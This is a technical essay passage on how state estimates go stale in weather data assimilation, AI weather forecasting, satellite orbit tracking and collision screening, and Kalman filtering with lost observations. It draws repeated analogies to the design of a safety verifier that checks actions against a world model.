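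Searching through a billion variables with the full model would take too long. ECMWF therefore runs the full model once, on a grid of about 9 kilometres in its 2019 set-up, and then searches for a correction with a simplified linear version on a grid of 50 to 80 kilometres. It adds the correction to the starting state, runs the full model again and repeats the search. Each round starts from a better estimate, so the linear approximation introduces less error. Lean and colleagues found large gains from a second round and little improvement after the sixth.

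### Where the background uncertainty comes from

The result depends heavily on B, the estimate of the background's errors. B determines how far an observation can move the state and how the correction spreads to places without observations. ECMWF originally calculated B from long-term statistics, so B did not change with the weather and understated the uncertainty around a developing cyclone.

ECMWF now runs an **Ensemble of Data Assimilations**, several 4D-Var analyses in parallel, each with slightly different observations and model states. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives an estimate of the background's uncertainty, as in the ensemble Kalman filter, but here each member has its own 4D-Var search. ECMWF combines this estimate of uncertainty with long-term statistics.

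The effect was visible in tropical cyclone Aere near the Philippines in May 2011. In an experiment that used ensemble-based uncertainties, readings from land stations also corrected the pressure in the poorly known area north-east of the storm, and the analysis placed the cyclone more accurately.

The ensemble is the most expensive part of ECMWF's assimilation system, although a redesign with simplified members made it about 30 per cent cheaper.

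### A billion variables and sixty million observations

At 60 million observations a day, a 12-hour window has about 30 million, or one for every 33 of the roughly one billion variables. The true imbalance is worse, because many observations are nearly redundant and some regions have few ground instruments. The analysis still works because the background supplies most of the state and the covariances extend each correction to unobserved variables. Neighbouring points also tend to vary together, so there are far fewer than a billion independent errors.

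An analysis can correct only what its state includes. Until recently, the sea surface was a boundary of ECMWF's atmospheric analysis. An upgrade that ECMWF (2026) scheduled for 12 May 2026 brought the ocean and sea ice into the same assimilation system. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), satellite readings that depend on both sea and air can now correct the analysis of both, and temperature readings from below the surface can reveal errors in the atmospheric analysis. The ocean data come from drifting floats, moored buoys, ships and sensors carried by elephant seals. Information about sea-surface temperature could reach the analysis up to 69 hours sooner.

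### What fresher data are worth

ECMWF runs two streams of analyses because its forecasts have to go out on schedule, before every observation has arrived. The main 12-hour cycle waits four hours after each window ends for late data, and its analyses supply the backgrounds. A faster "early-delivery" analysis starts from one of those backgrounds, uses a shorter window and produces the starting state for the main forecast.

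Even in the faster stream, more computing leaves less time to wait for data. Each round of the 4D-Var search took about 20 minutes, so every additional round moved the cutoff for new observations 20 minutes earlier. Lean and colleagues tested between one and ten rounds on data from the winter of 2017–18 and found that three gave the best result. From the fourth round onwards, the harm from losing recent observations outweighed the benefit of the extra computation.

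**Continuous data assimilation** removes most of this conflict by adding newly arrived observations at each round. The early rounds work with incomplete data and only have to provide a good starting point for the last one. ECMWF introduced the method on 11 June 2019, along with a longer window and a fourth round. After these changes, the early-morning analysis could use observations made up to 04:25 instead of 03:00, so its newest observation was 35 minutes old instead of 120 when the analysis was complete.

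The new set-up assimilated about 10 per cent more observations, most of them very recent, and cut medium-range forecast errors by 2 to 3 per cent. Forecasts can therefore reach two to three hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Neither adding new observations at each round nor lengthening the window did much alone, because most of the new observations fell outside the old window, and few of those from the added hours had arrived when the computation began. The fourth round added a further gain.

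Two to three hours is a substantial gain for the field. On one common measure, the useful range of ECMWF's forecasts grew by 0.65 days per decade between 2002 and 2022, or about an hour and a half per year. ECMWF attributes roughly 0.2 days of that to better observations and 0.45 to better models and assimilation methods. The 2019 change, which needed no new satellites, therefore matched between one and two years of ordinary progress.

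Transmission delays limit how much further this can go. Many low-orbiting satellites can transmit their data only when they pass over one of a few receiving stations. A network of local stations now delivers some of these readings within about half an hour, but coverage in the last part of the window is still sparse. A verifier with fast computers could face the same limit if its sensors reported late.

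### AI forecasts that start from an analysis

In February 2025, ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation. This neural network predicts the weather from patterns it learned from past data instead of solving physical equations. An ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts followed in July. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), AIFS typically reduces medium-range errors by 5 to 15 per cent compared with the IFS, although the ensemble uses a coarser grid (31 kilometres, against 9 for the IFS).

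AIFS replaced the forecast model but not the assimilation. Dance (2025), a data assimilation researcher at the University of Reading, points out that AIFS and the model it replaced both need an estimate of the present state before they can predict anything. AIFS also depends on assimilation for its training, because it learned largely from ERA5, a **reanalysis**. Forecasters make a reanalysis by running an assimilation system over decades of old observations to reconstruct past weather.

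The 2026 upgrade changed the analysis substantially. When ECMWF started the first version of AIFS from the new analyses, errors in its forecasts of near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent, because the network had adapted to the statistical properties of the old ones. ECMWF trained the second version further on examples of the new analyses, which removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. Developers of a verifier with a learned world model would likewise have to retest it after changing how they estimate the state.

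It is also less clear which observations improve an AI forecast. Dance notes that the usual methods for assessing an instrument's value were developed for physics-based models. Researchers have begun to test this by withholding data from both kinds of model, as in *OSEs with IFS and AIFS*.

In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that the latest available global analysis always describes the atmosphere as it was 6 to 12 hours ago. Their system, Google's newest, therefore supplements the analysis with hourly images from geostationary satellites, which arrive after about an hour. At 14:00, for example, the latest analysis is for 06:00. The model starts from a two-hour IFS forecast based on that analysis, valid at 08:00, and adds satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00.

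To measure the benefit, Rasp and colleagues compared hourly forecasts with forecasts from an identical model that could start only every six hours, so that only the start frequency differed. For rainfall, the hourly starts gained two to three hours of skill, mainly at short range. They also reduced the average age of the latest forecast by about three hours, so each hour of delay removed added up to an hour of skill. Variables that change more slowly than rainfall would presumably gain less.

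In a six-week test in July and August 2026, the AI system WeatherNext 3 had errors about 10 per cent lower than another AI system, the second version of the AIFS ensemble, in forecasting the upper atmosphere up to a week ahead. WeatherNext 3 still relies on an analysis made by 4D-Var.

### Forecasts straight from observations

ECMWF is also trying to forecast without an analysis, in a project called Artificial Intelligence – Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP). Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) introduced the project's model in *GraphDOP*. The model takes in and predicts only observations, and uses no analysis or reanalysis in training or at the start of a forecast.

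*AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, describes the current version. The network's encoder converts the last 12 hours of observations into 1,024 numbers at each point of a roughly one-degree grid. A second part moves this representation forward in time, and a decoder turns it into predicted readings for successive three-hour periods. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own predicted observations as new input. Nobody has to write an observation operator or specify B, because the network learns the relationships between instruments from past readings.

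They tested GraphDOP on June 2022 against an IFS forecast at the same reduced resolution. In the upper air over the northern middle and high latitudes, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate. Near the surface, GraphDOP's temperature errors started at 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS, and stayed lower until about the fourth day. Its errors for 10-metre wind were lower for all ten days. Errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attributed partly to missing data such as snow observations.

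Much of GraphDOP's advantage at the surface could come from its training on weather station readings, which were also the standard of comparison. The surface results therefore don't show that an analysis is unnecessary. WeatherNext 3, which does start from an analysis, also has an output trained on station readings. At short range, that output's temperature errors were up to 30 per cent lower than those of Google's previous model, even at stations not used in training.

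The upper-air results are a fairer test of the starting state. They are impressive for a model with no built-in physics, but GraphDOP is at a disadvantage because it begins each forecast with only 12 hours of observations, whereas the IFS background contains information from many earlier cycles. Boucher and colleagues are looking for ways to use longer sequences of observations.

ECMWF has also used an observation-only model to reconstruct past weather. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that the model's upper-level wind errors were close to those of ERA5 at a similar resolution. But the model made dry regions such as the poles too humid and lost some small-scale motion. ECMWF still regards conventional reanalyses as the trusted foundation for training AI models.

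Systems from other groups need more improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) presents an ensemble version of Aardvark, which also produces forecasts directly from observations. Averaging the ensemble reduced errors by 11 per cent compared with the original model. On a score for probability forecasts, however, the new version was 71 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble after one day and 9 to 17 per cent worse by day ten. The gap is widest at the start, which suggests that the weak point is the estimate of the present state. That weakness would most affect a verifier that checks the immediate effects of an action.

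Many of these systems also still rely on assimilation. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) notes that even end-to-end models usually train on reanalyses, and that models driven by observations alone still perform worse than operational forecasts. Rasp and colleagues add that most global systems of this kind are either not operational or coarser in resolution than conventional models. ECMWF is pursuing both approaches, which *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes as parallel and complementary.

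A system that drops the analysis can still be examined. Forecasters using 4D-Var can calculate how much each observation reduced or increased the forecast error, and Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, applied the same technique to the neural network. But the starting condition of a gatekeeper's proof would be harder to check. An analysis lists the temperature or pressure at each point, with an ensemble to show the uncertainty. GraphDOP's internal numbers have no stated meaning, and its training rewards a single best prediction without a range. Its decoder can predict a reading at any place and time, so the condition would have to refer to those predicted readings. Someone would have to measure separately how reliable they are.

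## How do satellite trackers keep positions current, and how fast do predictions go stale?

Satellite trackers have a far smaller state to estimate than weather services. Six numbers, the **orbital elements**, specify a satellite's position and velocity at one moment. *Orbital Errors in LEO Satellite Positioning* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set, in which two elements give the orbit's size and how far it departs from a circle, three angles give its orientation in space, and the sixth gives the satellite's place along it.

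If the Earth were a perfect sphere without air and nothing else pulled on the satellite, the first five elements would never change and the sixth would be easy to predict for years. In low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres, all six change because the Earth's gravity is uneven, the Sun and Moon pull on the satellite, sunlight pushes it, and thin air slows it. Air drag is the hardest of these to forecast because it depends on which way the satellite is facing and on the density of the upper atmosphere, which varies with solar activity.

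### From measurements to an orbit

Estimating the elements from measurements is called **orbit determination**. A radar measures a satellite's direction, its distance (from the delay of the echo) and its speed towards or away from the station (from the change in the echo's frequency). A telescope measures only direction, which gives two angles per reading, so it takes at least three readings to fix six numbers. A satellite that carries a receiver for GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS) can calculate its own position. Every satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network has one (Jankovic, *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, 2026), but outsiders have no access to the results.

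The tracker then looks for the orbit that best fits the readings, traditionally by **least squares**. Starting from a rough orbit, the tracker calculates the innovation d(k) for each reading, the difference between its actual and predicted values. A matrix A(k) describes how much the k-th predicted reading would change if each element changed slightly, and R(k) is the covariance of that reading's errors. The best correction to the elements is then

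δx = P Σₖ A(k)ᵀ R(k)⁻¹ d(k), where P = [Σₖ A(k)ᵀ R(k)⁻¹ A(k)]⁻¹

The tracker applies the correction and repeats the calculation until the orbit stops changing. This is the 4D-Var search without the background term. If the force model is right and the readings have independent errors, P is the covariance of the fitted orbit. Alternatively, a Kalman filter can do a sequential fit, correcting the orbit whenever a reading comes in.

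The time between readings matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose a tracker knows everything about an orbit except where the satellite is along it and how fast it is moving, and has two position readings, each good to 100 metres. If the readings are a day apart, a prediction for a week after the second one is typically about 1 kilometre off. If they are an hour and a half apart, the same prediction is about 16 kilometres off, because any error in the estimated speed builds up over a week, which is 112 times as long as the interval used to estimate it. A good fit therefore needs readings spread over a long period. But drag changes during that period, and a fit that assumes constant drag can recover only the average.

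### Published elements

The US Space Force publishes its fitted orbits as **two-line element sets** (TLEs). Each gives the orbital elements, the time they apply to and a drag term called B*. Users calculate a satellite's position at other times by running its TLE through a set of formulas called SGP4.

TLEs are designed to be used with SGP4. The elements in a TLE are averages. The fit removes the short-period wobbles in the orbit, and SGP4 puts them back. B* summarises the drag during the one or two days of the fit, and SGP4 assumes that similar drag will continue. Starlink satellites get about six new TLEs a day, compared with about one a day for the satellites in older accuracy studies.

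A TLE comes without a covariance, so users have to estimate its uncertainty themselves. Ma and colleagues do this by projecting each old TLE forward to the time of a later one, subtracting the later elements, and grouping the differences by the age of the older TLE. The average difference at each age is a bias that users can remove, and the spread gives a covariance that depends on age. When a few ground stations at known positions then take new measurements of the satellite, these statistics serve as the background for the correction. In simulations, this gave more accurate orbits than existing methods. A verifier that kept its old forecasts could use the same method to learn how its own errors grow.

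### Screening a week ahead

Trackers use the predictions mainly to prevent collisions. *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm* (Parker and Linares, 2024) describes the usual process, in which trackers project the path of every tracked object seven days ahead and search for pairs that will pass close to each other. Satellite operators are supposed to report their planned manoeuvres so that the projections can include them.

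For each close approach, the covariances of the two orbits give a probability of collision, and operators move a satellite if that probability is above a threshold they choose. Starlink's threshold is one in 30 million, according to an article in Stuff. Because the threshold is so low, the satellites manoeuvre often. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reports more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year.

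Such a threshold works only if the positions are fresh. Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within r = 10 metres, the predicted miss distance is d = 500 metres, and the uncertainty in their relative position has standard deviation σ in every direction. The probability of collision is then approximately

(r²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

With σ at 100 metres, the probability of a collision is one in 54 million, and neither satellite needs to move. At 350 metres it is one in 6,800, far above the threshold. At 50 kilometres it falls to one in 50 million, because the uncertainty covers so much space that any particular collision looks unlikely. The rule would therefore leave the satellites alone at 50 kilometres, when the tracker hardly knows where they are, just as it would at 100 metres, when the tracker knows that they will miss.

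A gatekeeper that blocked actions above a fixed probability of harm could have the same fault, approving more actions as its state estimate aged. One that required a proof covering every plausible starting state would err towards blocking instead. For trackers, a screening seven days ahead can identify pairs to watch, but the decision to manoeuvre has to wait for better data.

### How quickly Starlink predictions age

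Jankovic measured how fast predictions went stale for 501 Starlink satellites in April 2026. For each of 24,641 pairs of TLEs from the same satellite, Jankovic projected the earlier TLE forward to the time of the later one, about six hours, one day, three days or seven days on, and compared the two positions. Jankovic made each projection once with SGP4 and once with NASA's General Mission Analysis Tool, which calculates the forces on a satellite in detail, using a fine-grained map of the Earth's gravity and a model of the upper atmosphere. The NASA tool also used recorded solar activity, which a real forecast would have to predict.

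The table gives median errors in kilometres. The last two columns show SGP4's results for two generations of satellite at an altitude of about 550 kilometres.

| Age of the TLE | SGP4, all | Detailed physics, all | SGP4, older satellites | SGP4, newer "v2-mini" satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 3 days | 11.7 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 25.1 |
| 7 days | 38.5 | 76.0 | 15.7 | 101.7 |

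These errors grow quickly, but they don't keep doubling as errors in weather forecasts do. If SGP4's overall error had kept multiplying at the rate it did between six hours and three days, it would have passed 450 kilometres by day seven. Jankovic models the growth as a power of elapsed time, with an exponent for SGP4 of 0.75 to 1.44, depending on the group of satellites.

Two simple cases explain most of this range. A satellite in a slightly higher orbit takes longer to go round, so an error of δa in the orbit's average radius adds 3πδa to the position error with each revolution. A 10-metre error in radius therefore adds 94 metres per revolution. A Starlink satellite makes about 15 revolutions a day, so its predicted position is off by 1.4 kilometres after a day and 10 kilometres after a week. This error grows in proportion to time, so the exponent is 1. If the drag estimate is wrong instead,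 the error in the radius itself keeps growing, and the position error increases with the square of time. Most groups show a mixture of the two.

Both mechanisms move the satellite forwards or backwards along its path. Errors in that direction were about a hundred times larger than errors in height or to the side, however old the prediction was. After a week, the typical prediction still had the path right to within about a kilometre, but the satellite, which travels 7.6 kilometres each second, could reach a given point on it several seconds earlier or later than predicted. A tracker who could measure only one thing would therefore do best to time the satellite's passage.

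### Why the detailed physics did worse

The detailed model had the smaller error in only 25 to 35 per cent of pairs, depending on the age of the TLE. This is partly because, at six hours, most of the error comes from the TLEs themselves, so better physics can do little to reduce it.

The detailed model also started from an imprecise state. It needs the satellite's actual position and velocity, but SGP4's formulas reconstruct these from averaged elements only to within about a kilometre. SGP4 also has an advantage because Jankovic had to use it to calculate the "true" position from the later TLE, so some of its systematic errors appear in both the predicted and "true" positions and cancel.

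For predictions further ahead, the difference comes from drag. The Space Force fits B* to the satellite's recent motion, so B* accounts for whatever is unusual about that satellite or the air it has been passing through. The detailed model calculates drag from estimates of mass and area and a general model of the atmosphere, and any bias in these accumulates daily. Jankovic tested this on the v2-mini satellites by changing the assumed drag area by 20 per cent. The smaller area reduced the detailed model's median error by 9 per cent, far too little to close the overall gap, and the larger area increased it by 11 per cent.

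The v2-mini satellites were also the exception to the general result. Seven days out, the detailed model beat SGP4 in 73 per cent of their pairs at 550 kilometres and 55 per cent at 560. Jankovic suggests that the fitted B* value captures their drag less well because they are newer and larger. That would explain why modelling the physics explicitly improved the predictions for these satellites.

The study doesn't show how well the detailed model would predict from a starting state fitted with the same detailed physics, and Jankovic advises against using that model only for people who have just public TLEs. The predictions were worse because the state estimate didn't suit the model, as happened with ECMWF's AI model and the new analyses. Engineers who give a verifier a more realistic world model would have to re-estimate the state with that model, or the predictions might get worse.

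### The next TLE as a stand-in for the truth

Jankovic had no independent record of where the satellites were. What the comparison measures can be written as

measured difference = old TLE's error, carried forward + error added by the prediction − new TLE's error

To find out how much error the TLEs contribute, Jankovic took one well-tracked satellite from each of eight groups and compared TLEs about five hours apart. The median difference was 1.11 kilometres, and the groups ranged from 0.81 to 1.37. SGP4's error of 0.94 kilometres at six hours is no larger than this median, so it reflects the precision of public TLEs and is almost no use for measuring how predictions age. At seven days, a kilometre is only about 3 per cent of the total error, so the comparison is much more informative.

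The hidden error can be larger than the floor. If the old and new TLEs both place a satellite 500 metres too far forward, the measured difference is zero. Successive fits share assumptions about the satellite and the air, so some of their errors probably cancel in this way. A verifier that checked its forecasts only against its own later analyses would miss the same kind of error. To catch it, the verifier would need data from an instrument that isn't used in the analysis, such as the satellites' GNSS receivers in this case.

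The figures also exclude apparent manoeuvres. Jankovic discarded every pair in which the satellite's orbit had jumped by more than 100 metres, since this indicates a manoeuvre. That removed 19 per cent of the candidate pairs, and 46 per cent of the seven-day pairs in the highest group of orbits. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found prediction errors of up to 40 kilometres immediately after a manoeuvre. The figures also come from a month in which solar activity stayed moderate.

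### The storm of May 2024

Both of those conditions failed in May 2024, when the largest geomagnetic storm in more than 20 years reached the Earth. Clouds of charged particles from the Sun heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand, so satellites met denser air. With the atmospheric model that Jankovic later used, Parker and Linares estimated that the density at an altitude of 400 kilometres reached up to six times its value 12 hours earlier.

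Drag forecasts rely on forecasts of ap, an index of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. During the storm, ap rose to 400, the top of its scale. The US Space Weather Prediction Center's forecasts, issued up to three days ahead, all put the initial rise 100 to 300 points too low, even the most recent one. When the storm had mostly passed, the latest forecast was far too high. Parker and Linares think the method relied too heavily on persistence, the assumption that the next value will be close to the current one. This assumption works well in quiet periods but fails when conditions change suddenly.

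They report that one satellite, Kanopus-V 3, was sinking by about 38 metres a day before the storm and 180 metres a day during it. A prediction that assumed the old rate would have been about 10 kilometres off along the track after one day and 40 after two, by the same arithmetic as in the 10-metre example. New TLEs for the satellite also came out less often while it was sinking fastest, so there were fewer observations when predictions were going stale most quickly. A more accurate starting position would have helped little, because the error came from the forces assumed in the prediction, and only new measurements could reveal it.

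The satellites' own manoeuvres after the storm made the predictions worse. Parker and Linares looked for manoeuvres in the public record by counting satellites that rose more than 100 metres within three hours. Before the storm, about 300 of the nearly 10,000 active satellites in low orbit were manoeuvring. Afterwards, nearly half of all active satellites manoeuvred to regain lost height. Most were Starlink satellites, which correct their orbits automatically. Operators could not have planned these manoeuvres more than a few hours ahead, so the week-long projections did not include them.

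Each correction put a satellite back where its operator wanted it and invalidated everyone else's forecast of its position. Parker and Linares conclude that identifying close approaches was very difficult or impossible during the storm and for days afterwards, and that the screening had to start again from new positions. The North American military command that tracks satellites also lost track of many satellites for several days in the storms of 1989 and 2003, but there were far fewer satellites to collide with then.

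### The CRASH Clock

No two satellites collided in the 2024 storm. How much of that was luck depends partly on how long satellites can go without control before a collision becomes likely. Thiele and colleagues estimate this with the CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm). It is the expected time until two tracked objects in low orbit pass close enough to collide, if all satellites stop manoeuvring and can no longer control which way they face. They also intend it as a guide to what happens if operators lose track of where objects are.

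The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. In a shell around the Earth with volume V and n satellites per cubic kilometre, the rate of dangerous encounters is

½ n² A v V

where v is the average relative speed and A is the target area, a circle whose radius is the distance that counts as dangerous. The factor of one half prevents each pair from counting twice. Near 550 kilometres, where Starlink is densest, there is about one satellite per 5 million cubic kilometres. A shell 30 kilometres thick then holds about 3,600 of them. They pass each other at about 10 kilometres per second, and a dangerous distance of 10 metres gives an area of roughly 300 square metres. The rate comes to 0.09 encounters a day, or one every 11 days in that shell alone.

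Across all shells, and including debris and abandoned rocket stages, the clock's value τ was 5.5 days in June 2025. It was 164 days in January 2018, before the large constellations. These are averages, and the first encounter could come much sooner or later. The chance of at least one encounter within time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ), which gives 17 per cent for the first 24 hours in June 2025 and below 1 per cent in January 2018.

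The clock's absolute values depend heavily on what counts as dangerous. Thiele and colleagues use 10 metres between two satellites or rocket stages, 5 metres between one of these and a piece of debris, and 10 centimetres between two pieces of debris. A pass at these distances may or may not end in a collision. They justify the distances by noting that a v2-mini satellite is about 29 metres long and could be facing any way once it has lost control. With 4.8 and 2.4 metres in place of the first two distances, the clock stood at 23 days in 2025 and 701 in 2018. Its value is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four, but the thirtyfold fall is the same under either definition. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer outside the team, says in Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that the trend is more important than the exact number.

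Although operators arrange their constellations carefully, assuming that satellites are scattered randomly within each shell seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. Thiele and colleagues simulated the actual orbits and found an approach within 100 metres every 42 minutes, compared with the formula's prediction of one an hour. In one run, a satellite and a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of each other in the first three hours.

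Two other assumptions affect the estimate in opposite directions. The clock leaves out objects too small to track, which include more than a million potentially lethal pieces of debris, according to the Stuff article by Thiele and colleagues. Counting them would shorten the time to a collision. The clock is also calculated as if every satellite lost control at once. If only ground tracking failed, satellites with GNSS receivers could still hold their assigned places, and the time would presumably be longer.

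The first version of the paper put the CRASH Clock at 2.8 days for 2025. Co-author Aaron Boley told Live Science, in *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another*, that the team thought this estimate was slightly too short, and the revised paper gives 5.5 days. The clock has fallen since then. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page lists 3.8 days for 26 January 2026 and 3.0 for 20 March, and the latest version of the paper gives 2.5 days for 4 May, which is lower than the original estimate for 2025.

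With the clock at 2.5 days, a three-day loss of control would bring a 70 per cent chance of at least one dangerous encounter, compared with 2 per cent in 2018. If the clock based on the smaller distances has fallen in the same proportion since 2025, the chance would still be about 25 per cent. Predictions for an individual satellite may not go stale any faster than they did in 2018. The time available for recovery shrank because there are now many more objects to hit. A verifier's designers would therefore have to consider how close the system is to harm as well as how quickly the state error grows.

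## How often must a drifting system be observed?

The longest safe wait between corrections depends on how much state error a verifier can tolerate, how much error each correction leaves behind, and how fast that error grows. If errors keep doubling, the calculation is short. Let e₀ be the error just after a correction, T the doubling time, and E the largest error at which the verifier's checks are still reliable. After a time t the error is

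e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

and it reaches E when t = T log₂(E/e₀).

Measurements also take time to reach the model. With a latency L, each analysis describes the world as it was L ago, and it has to serve until the next measurement has come through the same delay. The longest observation interval is therefore

T log₂(E/e₀) − L

If the error doubles every two days and the tolerance is eight times the starting error, the error reaches the limit after three doublings, or six days. A latency of one day leaves an interval of five days between observations. If the latency were six days or more, no observation rate would keep the error below the limit.

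Better instruments lengthen the interval only slowly. Halving e₀ adds one doubling time, here two days, so extending the interval from six days to twelve would take an instrument eight times as accurate. Each day cut from the latency adds a full day to the interval.

The six-day interval is also correct only if e₀ is the actual starting error. If e₀ is a standard deviation and the errors are Gaussian, the actual error exceeds e₀ in magnitude about a third of the time. A designer who wants three standard deviations to stay within the same tolerance has a margin of 8/3 instead of 8, which shortens the interval to 2.8 days before subtracting latency.

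### Errors that grow as a power of time

The prediction errors that Jankovic measured for Starlink satellites grow roughly as A tᵏ, where A is the error after one hour, t is the time in hours and k is the exponent. For an error tolerance E, the longest wait between observations is then (E/A)^(1/k) hours. Doubling the tolerance multiplies this wait by 2^(1/k), whereas with exponential growth it only adds one doubling time. If k is 1, an error that doubles between day 1 and day 2 doubles again by day 4 and again by day 8.

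Some satellites must be observed much more often than others. If a tracker can tolerate an error of 10 kilometres, interpolating between Jankovic's medians for satellites at about 550 kilometres gives a wait of 4.8 days between observations for the older generations and 1.7 days for the newer v2-mini. Six hours after the starting elements, however, the two groups had almost the same median error, about one kilometre, so a short test would not have shown that the v2-mini needs observing nearly three times as often.

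Half of the predictions in each group were worse than the median, so even these waits are not safe intervals. At 540 kilometres, SGP4's errors after three and seven days ranged over a factor of about a thousand. Pooling all the satellites into one median would also hide how much faster errors grow for the v2-mini. The figures leave out satellites that manoeuvred.

A safety bound should use a high percentile of the error, measured separately for each kind of object and with manoeuvres included. If the 99th percentile were ten times the median, the safe interval between observations would be about five times shorter with a growth exponent of 1.44. In the two-day doubling example, a tenfold starting error would already exceed the eightfold tolerance, so no interval would be short enough.

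### Noise that enters during the wait

The doubling formula covers only the error left by the last correction. In most systems, new errors also enter between observations and then grow. The one-variable filter from earlier, with a growth factor of 1.2 and both noise variances equal to 1, includes both kinds of error. The table gives the standard deviation of the error once the filter has settled, for different observation intervals.

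| Steps between measurements | Just before a measurement | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 69 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column hardly changes, because a single reading always brings the error down to about the instrument's own error. The analyses are therefore about as accurate with a measurement every twenty steps as with one at every step. But a verifier that checks an action just before the next measurement has to work with the error in the middle column.

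For a tolerance of 11.1, the doubling formula would allow 13 steps between measurements, but the table shows that the limit is 10. The correct formula follows from the filter's prediction step. If V is the variance just after a correction, a the growth factor and Q the variance of the process noise, the variance n steps later is

P(n) = a²ⁿ (V + q) − q, where q = Q/(a² − 1)

In the long run, the new noise therefore acts like an extra starting variance of q. Here q is 2.3, while V is at most 1, so even a perfect instrument (V = 0) would extend the interval only from 10 steps to 11. In such a system, money is better spent on measuring more often or on improving the model's rules to lower Q.

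### Measurements that fail to arrive

Real observations arrive at irregular intervals. In Jankovic's sample, new orbital elements for a satellite typically appeared 4.8 hours after the previous ones, but one gap in ten was longer than 15.9 hours, and the longest was 108 hours.

Sinopoli and colleagues analysed the simplest version of this problem in 2004. A sensor takes a reading at every step, and each reading reaches the estimator with probability p, independently of the others. The Kalman filter makes its usual update when a reading arrives and otherwise keeps its forecast. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) restates the main result, which is that an unstable system has a critical arrival probability below which the mean error variance grows without limit.

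For one variable, the critical value follows from a short argument. The chance that the last s readings have all gone missing is (1 − p)ˢ. Over s steps without a reading, the variance grows by a factor of a²ˢ. The mean variance is therefore a sum of terms proportional to [(1 − p)a²]ˢ, which is finite only if (1 − p)a² is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/a²

If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 at every step, at least 31 per cent of the readings have to arrive, and if errors double, at least 75 per cent do. Mo and Sinopoli prove that this threshold doesn't depend on the noise levels, so more accurate sensors cannot compensate for a connection that loses too many readings.

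An arrival probability above the threshold keeps the mean variance bounded, but the error can still be very large. In the one-variable example, a probability of 0.31 is just above the threshold, and the root-mean-square error of the forecast is about 15, compared with 1.4 when every reading arrives. At about one step in 1,700, the last 20 readings are all missing and the standard deviation is at least 70.

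Losing readings at random is also worse than receiving the same number on a regular schedule. If every third reading arrives, the forecast variance averages 4.6. If each reading has a one-in-three chance of arriving, it averages about 35. The difference comes from occasional long gaps, during which the variance grows exponentially.

Long gaps also explain why a filter below the threshold can seem to work. With an arrival probability of 0.25, the last reading is at most three steps old more than half the time, and the standard deviation is then below 2.8. Rare long gaps still make the mean variance grow without limit, but a short trial might not include any.

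A verifier's designers would do better to set a tolerance and ask how often the filter will exceed it. In the example, the standard deviation rises above 11.1 only if the last ten readings all failed, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁰. To keep that probability below one in a million, about 75 per cent of the readings have to arrive, more than twice what the threshold requires.

Even that figure assumes that losses are independent. A broken cable or a storm removes many readings in a row, and gaps can come at the worst time, as in May 2024, when the satellite's published orbital elements became scarcer while it was sinking fastest. When losses are clustered, the distribution of gap lengths matters more than the average arrival rate.

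### Directions that regular timing hides

When a system has several variables, the timing of the readings can matter as much as their number. Park and Sahai (2013), in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, explain why with an example from Mo and Sinopoli. At each step, one variable is multiplied by 2 and the other by −2, and a single sensor reads their sum. The table shows what the sensor would read, without noise, for two starting states.

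| Step | Reading if the variables start at 3 and 1 | Reading if they start at 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | −16 |

Readings from even steps depend only on the sum of the two states' starting values, and readings from odd steps depend only on the difference, so both kinds are needed to determine the two states. A sensor that reported every second step would measure only the sum or only the difference, and an error in the other would quadruple between reports. Reporting every third step would keep the estimate accurate despite being less frequent, because the readings would alternate between odd and even steps.

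If a tank's level rises and falls once a day, someone who checks it at noon every day cannot tell the daily swing from a constant offset. A growing swing would look like a growing offset.

When readings are lost at random, the hidden direction lowers the loss rate that the filter can tolerate. The filter needs at least one recent reading from an even step and one from an odd step. If all s/2 readings of one kind are lost over s steps, one direction goes unobserved, even if the other readings arrive. This has probability ℓ^(s/2), where ℓ is the chance of losing a reading, and the variance grows by a factor of 4ˢ over the same time. The mean variance stays bounded only if 4√ℓ is less than 1, so ℓ must be below 1/16. For one variable that doubles at each step, the limit is 1/4. The required arrival rate therefore rises from 75 to about 94 per cent, even though neither variable grows any faster.

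Park and Sahai call such a group of growth factors an **eigenvalue cycle** (eigenvalue is the mathematical term for a growth factor of this kind). Factors belong to the same cycle if the ratio of any two becomes 1 when raised to some whole power. Here the ratio is −1, and (−1)² = 1, so the cycle has a period of two steps. For a cycle of period m and growth factor λ, the loss probability has to stay below

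1/|λ|^(2m/r)

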